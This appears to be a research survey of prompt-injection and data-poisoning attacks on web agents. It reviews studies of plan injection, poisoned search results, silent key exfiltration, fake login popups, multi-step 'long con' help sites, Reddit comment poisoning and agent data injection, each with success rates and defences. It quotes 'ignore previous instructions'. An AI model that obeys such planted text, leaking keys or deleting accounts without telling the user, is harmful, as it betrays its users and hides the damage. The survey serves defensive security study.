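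The researchers attacked two open-source web agents, both running mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses one step at a time, based on the request and its history. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into steps and a second component that carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner checks progress against the plan.

The planner often rejected steps unrelated to the task, so the researchers also wrote steps on the same subject, and then chains in which each step seemed to follow from the last. In one example, the user wants a recipe. The altered plan also looks for restaurants near the user that serve the dish, then enters the user's name, address and date of birth on the attacker's website. For each goal, the researchers wrote 15 cases and ran each five times on Agent-E.

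| Attacker's goal | Unrelated step | Step on the same subject | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a factual question | 0% | 18.7% | Not tested |
| Chosen answer to a question of opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Private data sent to the attacker | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

Factual questions were the hardest to corrupt, presumably because the agent found the right answer on the web. A subjective question, such as which product has been most influential, has no right answer that could contradict the plan.

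A second experiment compared plan injection with ordinary prompt injection on 45 browsing tasks. The attacker always wanted the user's private details, and a language model adapted the injected text to what the agent was doing. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added safety rules to the system prompt and tagged web content as data. Prompt injection became much less effective, but chained injections into the stored material still worked 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

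The tags covered web content but not the plan, so the result mainly shows that a defence for one channel doesn't protect another. It does not show that models trust their memory more than web pages, since the two attacks worked about equally well before the defences were added. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and Patlan and colleagues report early signs that stronger reasoning models resist better.

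The main uncertainty is how an attacker would reach the plan. The researchers altered it directly, and Agent-E keeps a plan for only one session, which leaves an attacker little time. They suggest insecure files on the user's device, outside cloud storage and malicious browser extensions as possible routes. They also cite a database of users' chats that the AI company DeepSeek left open to the public in January 2025. In earlier work on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents, some of the same researchers didn't need direct access to stored data. They planted text in a conversation, the agent saved it to a shared history, and the text later caused the agent to redirect other users' cryptocurrency payments.

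Clicking one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft investigated was enough to change an assistant's memory. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, the buttons' effect varies between assistants and has changed as providers have improved their defences.

### Why a good reputation doesn't help

Reputation checks rely on facts such as a domain's age, its history and whether anyone has reported it, so a newly breached site passes them. An allow-list, which limits an agent to sites someone has chosen to trust, has the same weakness because it doesn't check what those sites contain now.

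An allow-list can fail even when one company runs everything on it. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* describes an Anthropic extension that trusted every address under claude.ai. One of these addresses had a flaw that let outsiders run their own code there, so an attacker could control the extension as soon as the user visited a malicious page. Anthropic has fixed the problem. Trusting only exact addresses would have been safer than trusting the whole domain.

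Security tools have a similar gap with software installations. In the Pandex study, they would have recorded a trusted agent using a standard installer to fetch a package from a well-known library, which is a routine task for programmers.

### Remedies for owners and for agents

A site's owner can record what each file should contain and set up an alert for any change. This suits llms.txt files, which are short and seldom edited. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found 110 companies in the hosting industry that publish such a file and concluded that none had a control that would detect a change. An outside audit could easily miss private monitoring, so some of these companies may have such a control.

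File checks work less well on content that changes constantly, such as a hotel's prices and posts, which WordPress stores in a database. They can also miss later changes to text that a script fetches from elsewhere, because the script's file on the site stays the same. They would not have caught the Clerk problem, since Clerk's file never changed. Clerk needed to check that it owned every name the file mentioned.

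Owners also need to check their site as an outside visitor would see it. The scripts Rapid7 found stayed inactive for logged-in administrators, so an owner who checked while logged in would have seen nothing wrong. The NCSC recommends testing from several networks and with several user-agent strings. To catch text meant for AI, an owner could include the strings of well-known AI agents.

An agent can protect itself by comparing a page with an earlier copy or a separate source. This works best for details that rarely change, such as a bank account number, a phone number or an installation command. Room prices change so often that checking them this way would produce constant false alarms. The separate source also has to be independent. In the Aurascape case, the scammers put the same phone numbers on many sites, so an agent that counted matching pages would have become more confident in the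 wrong answer.

Zscaler's DeBank test is the closest evidence that comparison works for agents, but it used a lookalike site. On a breached site, the address is correct and only part of the content is wrong, which is probably harder to spot.

Fast removal limits how many agents read the planted text. By the time Rapid7 investigated, the sites in the first reports no longer showed the fake check. Rapid7 attributes this to a mistake in the attacker's code, which kept blocking the page instead of disappearing after one click, so owners and visitors easily noticed it. Hidden instructions for agents would not disrupt the page this way and could stay up much longer.

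The NCSC warns that malicious code often returns within days of removal if the intruder has left behind an administrator account or a scheduled task, and it advises replacing files with known clean copies rather than repairing them one by one. Its guide was written for malware aimed at people and includes no tests with agents. If an agent saved the planted text to its memory, that memory would need cleaning too, because repairing the website doesn't change it.

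## Experiments in which the attacker controls the whole page

Nobody has publicly confirmed a break-in that planted instructions for agents, so the best evidence of what such an intruder could do comes from experiments in which researchers let an agent read a page they fully control. Most of the results apply to both hostile owners and intruders, although an intruder also has the advantage of an address the user trusts.

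### One bad website among the search results

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a single unreliable website turns up in an ordinary search. They generated 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: planted instructions, harmful advice, misinformation, bias and advertising. In each case, a user asks a harmless question, and the agent receives the text of the top five Google results, followed by a page that a language model wrote for the test. The attack succeeds if the agent's answer contains the harm the page was meant to cause. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded using a checklist, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments more than 95% of the time.

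The researchers tested 17 models in three set-ups. In the simplest, the harness searches once for the user's exact words and gives the model the results. In the second, the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The third is a "deep research" system, which splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

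| Set-up | Planted instructions | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed search | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Model decides when to search | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

The 90.5% is the highest overall rate in the study. The lowest is 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the set-up where the model decides when to search. In that set-up, GPT-5 followed none of the planted instructions, though it was still vulnerable to other risks. Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist, presumably because a false claim stands out less in a search result than an instruction does.

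Deep research resisted the attack better mainly because it searched more. The attacker's page appeared only in the first search's results, so every later search brought in genuine pages that could contradict it. When Dong and colleagues required both of the more flexible set-ups to search nine times, the attack succeeded 36.7% of the time in the simpler one and 46.2% in deep research. Without that requirement, the simpler one stopped searching early, and the attack succeeded about 74% of the time. A real attacker could weaken this protection by publishing the same claim on several sites, as scammers have done with false phone numbers.

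The researchers kept only test cases in which the bad page had already misled another small model, Qwen3-8B, which raises the success rates. They also put the page last in the results and did not ask its writer to be persuasive, and both choices lower the rates. They present the rates as a measure of how susceptible agents are under test conditions, and warn against reading them as the failure rate in ordinary use.

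Two simple defences had limited effect. A warning about unreliable websites barely helped GPT-4.1-mini. Having the same model screen each page beforehand caught 44.2% of the bad pages and roughly halved the attack's success rate. The model could therefore recognise many of the pages when it was only checking them, but often relied on them when answering a question.

These agents could only write answers, so any loss would depend on what the user did next. Dong and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key.

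### Leaking data while summarising a page

An agent with tools can do harm that doesn't appear in its answer. Lan and colleagues gave a web-request tool to an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put a secret key in its context. The user asked only for a summary of a page. The attacker controlled the page's title, search-engine description, text and links, and used them to describe sending the key to an outside server as a routine check. A run counted as a successful attack if any request reached the attacker's server.

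The attack succeeded in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). No leaks occurred in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary summary with no sign of the leak, so a safety check that examined only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them.

Where the attacker put the instruction made little difference. When the page told the agent to send the whole key at once, the attack worked in every run with the instruction in the title, text or links, and in 96.7% of runs with it in the description, which visitors never see. Redirects also made little difference. The attack worked in 89% of the runs that went through a chain of up to three redirects, which made up half of the total, and in 88% of direct visits. A defender who checks the address the user typed would therefore learn little about the page the agent ends up reading.

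The attacker also tried to get past filters that look for complete keys by telling the agent to send the key in four pieces. Averaged across the configurations, requests reached the server in 77% of these runs, down from 99%. The first request contained a recognisable piece of the key in 26% of runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the key whole. Lan and colleagues treat the fall from 97% to 26% as a gain in stealth, but some of it may have occurred because small models failed to follow the instructions.

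In tests of 30 runs each, a rule in the system prompt against obeying web content cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%, and tags marking the page as untrusted had no effect. Blocking requests to any domain outside a short approved list stopped every leak. This works whatever the model does, but an attacker who had compromised an approved domain could still collect the data there.

The experiment is good evidence that a leak can be invisible to the user, but poor evidence of how often current agents would leak. Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker with a minimal system prompt, explicit directions for calling tools and a key in plain view, and they tested only one small model. They argue that stronger models could be at greater risk because they follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test this. GPT-5's perfect score against the planted instructions in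 the search study suggests the opposite.

### A false login, step by step

A page owner can also ask for the user's details openly. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. To each copy they added a popup saying visitors should log in before continuing, with a button leading to a false login page. They gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, such as finding or comparing information. The agents received invented personal details as background to the task, so they had something to enter.

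The attacker in this study does not know what the user asked for. For each page, GPT-4o summarised the content, guessed what visitors might want to do there and wrote a reason for logging in. It revised any wording that failed to persuade two test models. The resulting popup is closer to false data than to a competing command, because an agent deceived by it is still trying to complete the user's task.

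Guo and colleagues first ran Browser-Use, an open-source web agent, with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent opened the false login page in 93% of tasks and entered personal details in 86%. They then compared three agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o, which entered details in 68% to 89% of tasks. Gemini and Claude nearly always finished the form once they had opened it, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek sometimes left it half filled or returned to the original task. The researchers suggest that being good at finishing tasks makes an agent easier to exploit with this attack.

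The table below shows how a complete attack could go in the Porto hotel room example. Guo and colleagues tested the popup, the login page and the form. The remaining steps use ordinary web techniques, including cloaking and redirects, which other researchers have tried on agents.

| Step | What a page owner can do | What a reviewer on an honest site can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the page | Detect the agent and prepare a version that people never see | Nothing, since everyone gets the same review |
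| The server replies | Redirect the agent to another address, or add text in the headers | Nothing |
| The page loads | Run a script that opens a popup saying that only members can see room prices | Make the same claim in the text of a review |
| The agent tries to log in | Show a login page designed to match the hotel's | Post a link, if the platform allows it |
| The agent enters the guest's details | Copy each field with a script, even before the agent submits the form | Ask the agent to send the details elsewhere or post them in a reply |
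| The agent carries on | Accept any password and redirect the agent to a normal booking page | Nothing |

The guest's details leak at the fifth step, and the sixth makes the leak hard to notice. The agent reports that it has booked a room, and a user who checks the site later sees the harmless version. An attacker who posts a review can get the same control only by sending the agent to a page they own, as Zenity Labs did with its comment on X.

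An intruder with full control of the hotel's server has all of these powers and the hotel's real address. That could matter if the agent uses a password manager, which normally fills in a password only at the address where the user saved it. The password manager should therefore fill in the password on a breached site but not on a copied one. The experiment could not show this difference, because the agents already had the personal details in their context.

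Page owners can also load another site inside their own page. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* says that if an agent can read both, the browser's separation of the two is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### Old scams and honest help

The false login is an old phishing trick that needed little adaptation. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) argues that research on agentic browsers has concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked the attacks that criminals already use on people. The study classifies 20 attacks of both kinds, builds 18 of them, and tests how well 14 carry over by reproducing them on four major models from several companies. Ten traditional web threats also work against agents, often in a more damaging form, because the agent mistakes a step in the scam for a step in its task. The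 study mainly shows how many kinds of attack can work, and is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would suffer one.

An agent can make this mistake even on a page that contains no deceptive text. In *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one page for choosing a course included a field for a credit card number, which an agent might fill in. An agent called SeeAct took the unsafe action 50.0% of the time on pages like this and 49.4% of the time on pages with planted instructions. Wu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" sometimes make the model more cautious, while a plain form does not. These results also mean that some of the unsafe actions counted as successful attacks in other experiments may have happened without the attack. Running the same task on a page without the attack would test this.

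An attacker who controls a whole website can delay the harmful instruction. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, built help sites that first give five pieces of correct advice that the agent can check. The site then presents something harmful as the next required step, such as deleting files, running untrusted code or sending a letter in the company's name. They tested coding agents on office tasks, such as processing a travel claim, in simulated company systems. In all 56 scenarios, the agent could finish the task without the harmful step. An attack counted as successful only if it actually changed something on the company's server.

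| Agent and model | No correct advice first | Five correct steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 60.7% |

Four more conventional injection attacks, without the helpful advice, averaged between 20% and 32% across the three agents. Xu and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as trust-like but do not claim to know what happens inside the model. The extra steps also make the task and the context longer, which could itself have an effect. Either way, a short safety test with one hostile page would miss most of the danger.

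In the same agent, the attack worked in 67.9% of scenarios with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash and 25.0% with GLM-5.1. The older model checked more and was more willing to refuse.

Xu and colleagues also tested a defence. They listed sensitive actions in the system prompt and told the agent to take one only if the user or company had authorised it and the task could not be done safely without it. This blocked the attack in all 56 scenarios on both Codex and ZCode, and the agents still completed every task. However, the test used the original attack. An attacker who knew about the rule might instead try to persuade the agent that the action was necessary and already approved.

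### A provider that steers the user's assistant

Sometimes the attacker is a real business whose offer the user might want. Wang and colleagues studied this with proactive assistants, which make suggestions without being asked. The assistant compares three options, and the provider of one plants instructions in the text attached to its own offer. The provider cannot see the user's data or change the factual record of any option. It has less power than a site owner, but the assistant has a good reason to read its text.

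The planted text instructs the assistant to recommend the provider's option, connect it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The provider does not need to know anything about the user, because the assistant supplies the personal reasons.

GPT-5 acted as the assistant and each of six models played the user, with 144 cases for each combination of user model, environment and condition. Averaged over the six models, the share of simulated users who chose the provider's option rose sharply in all three test environments.

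| Environment | How the assistant works | Neutral text | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Follows the user's activity across apps and reads local notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | First decides whether to step in at all | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Retrieves memories of the user | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Personal reasons accounted for much of the attack's effect. With GPT-5 playing both roles in PARE, 11.8% of simulated users chose the option after neutral text and 43.8% after instructions that only told the assistant to favour it. Adding personal reasons raised the rate to 79.9%, and adding both personal reasons and offers of help raised it to 88.2%. Adding only offers of help lowered the rate from 43.8% to 34.0%. In a follow-up test, simulated users rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration for them, however detailed it was. An attack like this could be hard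 to notice because everything the assistant tells the user may be true.

The harm is also harder to define than that of a stolen password. In a third of the cases the provider's option was the strongest of the three, so choosing it was probably fine. When it was worse in quality and cost, some users still chose it because of the instructions, but fewer did. The option always met the user's basic requirements, so the study does not show that a provider could sell someone an unsuitable product.

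In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5 again played both the user and the assistant, which could exchange up to five rounds of messages. The simulated user fully agreed to the provider's goal in six tasks with the planted text and in two without it. The assistant supported that goal in at least one reply in 92% of tasks with the planted text, compared with 32% without it, so it often argued for the provider without persuading the user. All of these users were language models, and real people might be more suspicious or less attentive.

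### How the agent came to visit the page

Like Lan and colleagues, most of these researchers guarantee that the agent is exposed to the attacker's page. Dong and colleagues insert the page into the search results, and Guo and colleagues start the agent on the page.

Xu and colleagues are the exception. They put harmless versions of their 56 help sites on public domains and let ZCode search the web through Bing. The agent found the right site in 46 of the 56 scenarios (82.1%) and followed its advice in 43. In the ten scenarios where it missed the site, pages with similar titles ranked higher.

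That is surprisingly high for new websites, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the company's workflow and what the agent was likely to search for. The sites also dealt with specialised tasks, so they probably had few competing pages. An attacker targeting agents that search for a hotel in Porto would have to outrank large booking companies.

There is some evidence that low-quality sites rank highly in ordinary searches. Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without web search, and searching changed its answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Most such sites are probably run for advertising money rather than to hijack agents, so 4.3% is not an estimate of exposure to attacks.

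Search rankings matter less to an intruder on a breached site than how many agents visit before the owner repairs the page, and none of these experiments measures that number.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The studies count different things, so ranking their headline figures does not show which attack is more dangerous.

| Study | What counts as success | How the study counts tries | Reported rate |
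|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The answer contains the intended harm | Average of three runs | 4.6% to 90.5% |
| Lan and colleagues | Any request reaches the attacker's server | Share of all runs | 88.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | The agent enters personal details in the false form | Share of tasks | 86% |
| Xu and colleagues | The company's server records the harmful action | Either of two tries | 71.4% |
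| Wang and colleagues | The simulated user chooses the provider's option | One run per case | 60.6% to 86.9% |

The number of tries alone can change a result a lot. If an attack has the same chance $p$ of working on each of two independent tries, the chance that it works at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

The 71.4% that Xu and colleagues report would then correspond to a chance of about 47% per try. If each scenario either always worked or never did, the chance per try would be 71.4%. The real figure is probably in between. Similarly, Guo and colleagues report that their attack worked on 86% of tasks with Browser-Use, but when they allowed nine tries per page, it worked at least once on every page.

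Studies also differ in whether they count runs in which the agent could not have operated the page even without an attack. Suppose that in 100 runs, the attack succeeds in 20, the agent resists it in 40, and the agent cannot operate the page in the other 40. The attack success rate is 20% if all runs count, but 33% if the last 40 are excluded. Wu and colleagues exclude such runs, because including them makes an incompetent agent look secure.

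The results also depend on the harness. With GPT-4o, the Agent-E harness resisted 83.8% of attacks and the Skyvern 2.0 harness resisted 42.9%. These figures include harmful requests from users as well as hostile pages. With Claude Opus 4.5, Agent-E resisted 75.2% and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 77.6%. GPT-4o therefore looks safer than Claude Opus 4.5 in Agent-E but much more dangerous in Skyvern 2.0, so a test in a single harness can't settle which model is safer in general.

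The text of the attack also affects how often it works. The instructions taken from the public web, most of them crude, worked in only 1.6% of runs, although the models in that test had no tools.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. The rise from 25.0% to 85.7% when a site first gives Codex five correct steps is strong evidence that the earlier help makes the attack more effective. The 86% for the false login is close to that 85.7% only by coincidence, and the two figures can't be used to judge which attack is the bigger threat.

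## Experiments with comments, reviews and other contributed text

A person who posts a comment controls only a few lines, but those lines can appear on a page that agents already visit. Most experiments with hostile pages give the agent the page directly, so they can't show how much an attacker gains from that existing traffic. One study of comments measured both how often agents encountered the planted text and how often they used it.

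### The same pages for many questions

Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech published *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* in May 2026 and later revised it. They tested three open research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. STORM researches a topic from several simulated perspectives, Co-STORM has simulated experts discuss it, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and picks the most relevant passages for each part of the report. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

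The researchers used 176 questions in 11 topic groups. Most questions in a group are rewordings of the same request, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service or which dating apps suit divorced men over 50. The researchers picked topics where people often rely on forums and where bad advice could do harm, so the questions are not typical of web searches.

For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 question groups had a user-written page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. STORM had 163 of these recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in a group. Pages recurred most for questions about cancelling a service and hardly at all for questions about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' sites dominate the supplement results.

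An attacker cannot know how a user will word a question or what the agent will search for. Recurring pages largely solve that problem, because the attacker can run some obvious searches, see which threads keep appearing and post there. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so one comment could reach users of both.

### Thirteen words in a search result

Posting fake recommendations on Reddit would have misled real readers, so Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack with software that sat between the agent and the search engine. The software added a promotional sentence to the search result only if the agent's own search returned the chosen page. It did not change any live pages.

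The sentence praised an invented product or business, such as a dating app called SilverPath or a Mexican restaurant near Austin. It contained no instruction, so the attack was planted false data rather than indirect prompt injection. In the main test, the sentence had about 13 words and followed a search snippet of about 25 words. The attack succeeded if the finished report named the invented product or business.

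No report mentioned the product unless the agent had been exposed to the sentence, so the overall rate is the product of two others:

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}]$$

The table shows the results of altering one or three pages per topic. For Co-STORM with one altered page, the product is 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%.

| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention if exposed | Mention overall |
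|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

Co-STORM was the most likely to repeat the claim once exposed, because it adds every snippet to its notes. STORM repeated it most often overall because it was exposed more often, retrieving about 28 pages per question compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. Extra searching protected agents in the tests by Dong and colleagues, but the bad page in those tests appeared only in the first search. A popular Reddit thread can appear in later searches too, so searching more also gives the attacker more chances.

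The results also varied by subject. When exposed to the planted text, STORM always recommended an invented roadside assistance company but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that a new breakdown service blends into a discussion of alternatives, while models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency.

These rates probably overstate what an ordinary commenter could achieve. The model that wrote the promotional text had seen 80% of the questions in each group, while a real attacker would have to guess their wording. More importantly, the simulation put the planted sentence in Google's snippet whenever the page came up, but a commenter can't choose which lines of a thread the snippet shows.

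### Whole threads and a wider range of questions

A second test avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. When exposed to the added text, Co-STORM mentioned the invented product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. These rates are 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the snippet test with three altered pages.

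The overall rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, even though the added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. Reading the whole thread therefore weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The end of a thread is a poor position for an attacker's comment, and the attacker could use fake votes to move it up.

The revised paper adds a test in which Co-STORM answered 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. The planted snippet promoted a nonexistent supplement. Co-STORM was exposed to the snippet in 21.5% of runs and mentioned the supplement in 46.5% of those, or 10% of all runs. The 46.5% is close to the 50.6% in the main test, so most of the drop in the overall rate came from lower exposure. The questions were much more varied than rewordings of one request, and the same threads came up less often. The 10% is probably a better estimate of what an attacker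 could achieve across a whole subject, while the higher figures apply to narrow topics with one popular thread.

### A large gap between OpenAI and Gemini

Zhang and colleagues could not intercept the searches of commercial research agents, so they counted only the sources that these agents cited. Across the 176 questions, user-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). The share was between 17% and 19% for the three open agents.

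If OpenAI's agent retrieves as few of these pages as it cites, a Reddit comment would seldom reach it. But an agent can use a page without citing it, so citations may understate exposure. The researchers did not attack either product, and Gemini may be better than GPT-4o-mini at ignoring a planted recommendation. Still, the gap shows that a research agent can produce reports with very few citations to forums.

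### Blocking, filtering and moderating

The simplest defence is to block the platforms. The researchers blocked eight in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, so that comments on those sites couldn't reach the agent. Nikolić and colleagues propose a more selective form of this defence, masking, which hides only the contributed parts of a page.

The paper concludes that blocking makes reports worse, but the measured loss was tiny. With blocking, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score given by another model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would not capture the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible for a question such as how to cancel a contract when the company makes it difficult, where other customers' posts may be more informative than the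 official site. Blocking also misses small forums that aren't on the list and doesn't protect against compromised sites.

Automatic filters that need little computation did badly. One common method measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. It works against attacks that use garbled strings of characters, but this promotional text was more fluent than real comments. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore discard genuine comments and keep the planted ones. The three detectors tested scored between 0.62 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

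A language model could instead screen each user-written snippet, which would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. The researchers give no figures for how many planted snippets this would catch. Checking the finished report for oddities doesn't look promising either, because the attack may change only a sentence. Successfully attacked reports differed less from their clean versions than two clean reports on the same topic usually differed from each other.

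Moderators can remove planted text at the source, and some have already had to act. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* describes a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs. The moderators said companies were using the community to influence AI search. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), the ban covers standalone posts, and members can still discuss these subjects in weekly threads. The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides. Reports of this spam led Zhang and colleagues to add the supplements test to their revised paper.

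In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator gives the example of a spammer who posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app while asking for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies, then edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the post. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can hardly ban recommendations for good restaurants just because one might mislead a language model. Reddit replied that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years.

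Weekly threads give moderators fewer places to watch. They could also help an attacker if agents start retrieving them, because one comment there would reach every agent that searches for the subject.

### Agents that act on the sites they read

Prompt injection can make a research agent mislead its user, and it can also make an agent logged in to a site delete the user's account. The Reddit comment used to take over a Comet user's account is one example of a successful attack. Benchmarks measure how often such attacks succeed by running many of them on copies of websites.

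WASP, a 2025 benchmark, used sandboxed versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site. The attacks were written by hand from fixed templates, and the location of each one was also chosen by hand. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks usually achieved only part of their goal, often getting the agent to click a link.

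MUZZLE automates the search for better attacks. It first runs the agent on a harmless task and records everything the agent reads. It ranks the places where an attacker could write, posts a placeholder in the best one, and checks where it appears in the agent's context. It then rewrites the malicious instruction until the model starts to deviate from the user's task. If the full attack fails, MUZZLE tries different wording or a different place.

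The attacker in this study can write comments, messages, profile pages and form fields, and can host websites, but can't change a site's code, the agent or the model's training. To prepare, the attacker runs a copy of the agent and watches the messages it exchanges with the model. This takes more work than writing a comment by hand, but requires no special access to the victim.

Syros and colleagues ran the attacks on a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified advertising site and a database tool. They report 44 successful attacks, counting each run as one attack, and their tables add up to 100 runs. The goals included deleting an account, posting a scam link and giving a stranger access to a code repository.

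Comments and replies worked better than new posts, because new posts quickly sank down the forum's feed and the agent never saw them. As in the Cornell study, the attacker did best by writing on a page the agent was going to read anyway.

A comment could also cause damage on another site. In two of five runs, a reply to a classified ad led the agent to log in to a separate database with the user's stored password and delete a table of orders. In another attack, the agent running GPT-4o entered the user's forum password on the attacker's fake verification page in four of five runs, although the model often resisted direct requests to reveal passwords.

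GPT-4o sometimes started an attack but did not finish it. On the forum, it adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs and completed it in 7. GPT-4.1 adopted the goal in 10 runs and completed it every time. A benchmark that counts only the agent's first wrong step would make GPT-4o look more dangerous than GPT-4.1.

Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attacks with WASP's fixed template, in ten runs on each of three sites. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time, and the template succeeded 20% of the time. The comparison favours MUZZLE, because the researchers picked goals that it had already achieved. Even so, the large gap suggests that an agent can resist fixed templates well and still be easy to attack.

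These results are less informative about current products because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, and neither agent framework had a dedicated defence. MUZZLE also inserted the final text through the sandbox's back end, so a real comment form might have shortened or rejected it. *Conartist* extends this kind of automated testing to other places where outsiders can write, including inboxes, shared files and databases that accept records through an ordinary form.

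### From a Reddit post to the attacker's own site

An attacker can also use a short post to bring agents to a site that would otherwise have no visitors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this on Anthropic's Computer Use agent in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They built a website for a fictional "AI-enhanced" refrigerator, with a form asking for card details, and used Reddit posts to tell agents to continue on that site.

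The agent gave away the card details in all ten trials when it started from the Reddit post, but refused or failed in all ten when the researchers gave it the website's address directly. In similar tests that started from Reddit, the agent downloaded and ran an unknown file in ten of ten trials and sent phishing emails from the user's account in ten of ten others. Plain posts with little explanation worked better than elaborate ones with pictures.

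Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the agent's trust in Reddit. That may be right, but the Reddit post also contained a statement that visiting the site would fulfil the user's request, and the bare address they compared it with did not. A better test would also put the same post on an unknown website.

The 100% rates also don't measure how likely an agent is to encounter the post, because the researchers counted from the moment the agent was looking at it. They had chosen an obscure product so that agents could find their posts without the team flooding busy communities, and an attacker targeting a popular product would face far more competition. The agent they tested is now old, but Zenity Labs used a comment on X in much the same way against ChatGPT Atlas in 2026.

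### Comments that imitate the page's own structure

Contributed text can also take over an agent's action without containing any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) exploit the numbers that a harness assigns to page elements, which the model uses to choose what to click.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contains text that looks like another entry in the harness's list of page elements, a "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. To get the rest of the reviews, the model chooses that number. The harness clicks "Buy Now", the only real button with that number, and buys the product while the model is still trying to summarise the reviews.

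Choi and colleagues call this *agent data injection*. They divide the model's input into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. Element numbers and the names of commenters belong to $D_T$, because the site or the harness supplies them. The text of a comment belongs to $D_U$. The attacker places some text $D_A$ inside the untrusted part. In an ordinary instruction attack, the model then behaves almost as if that text were part of its instructions:

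$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

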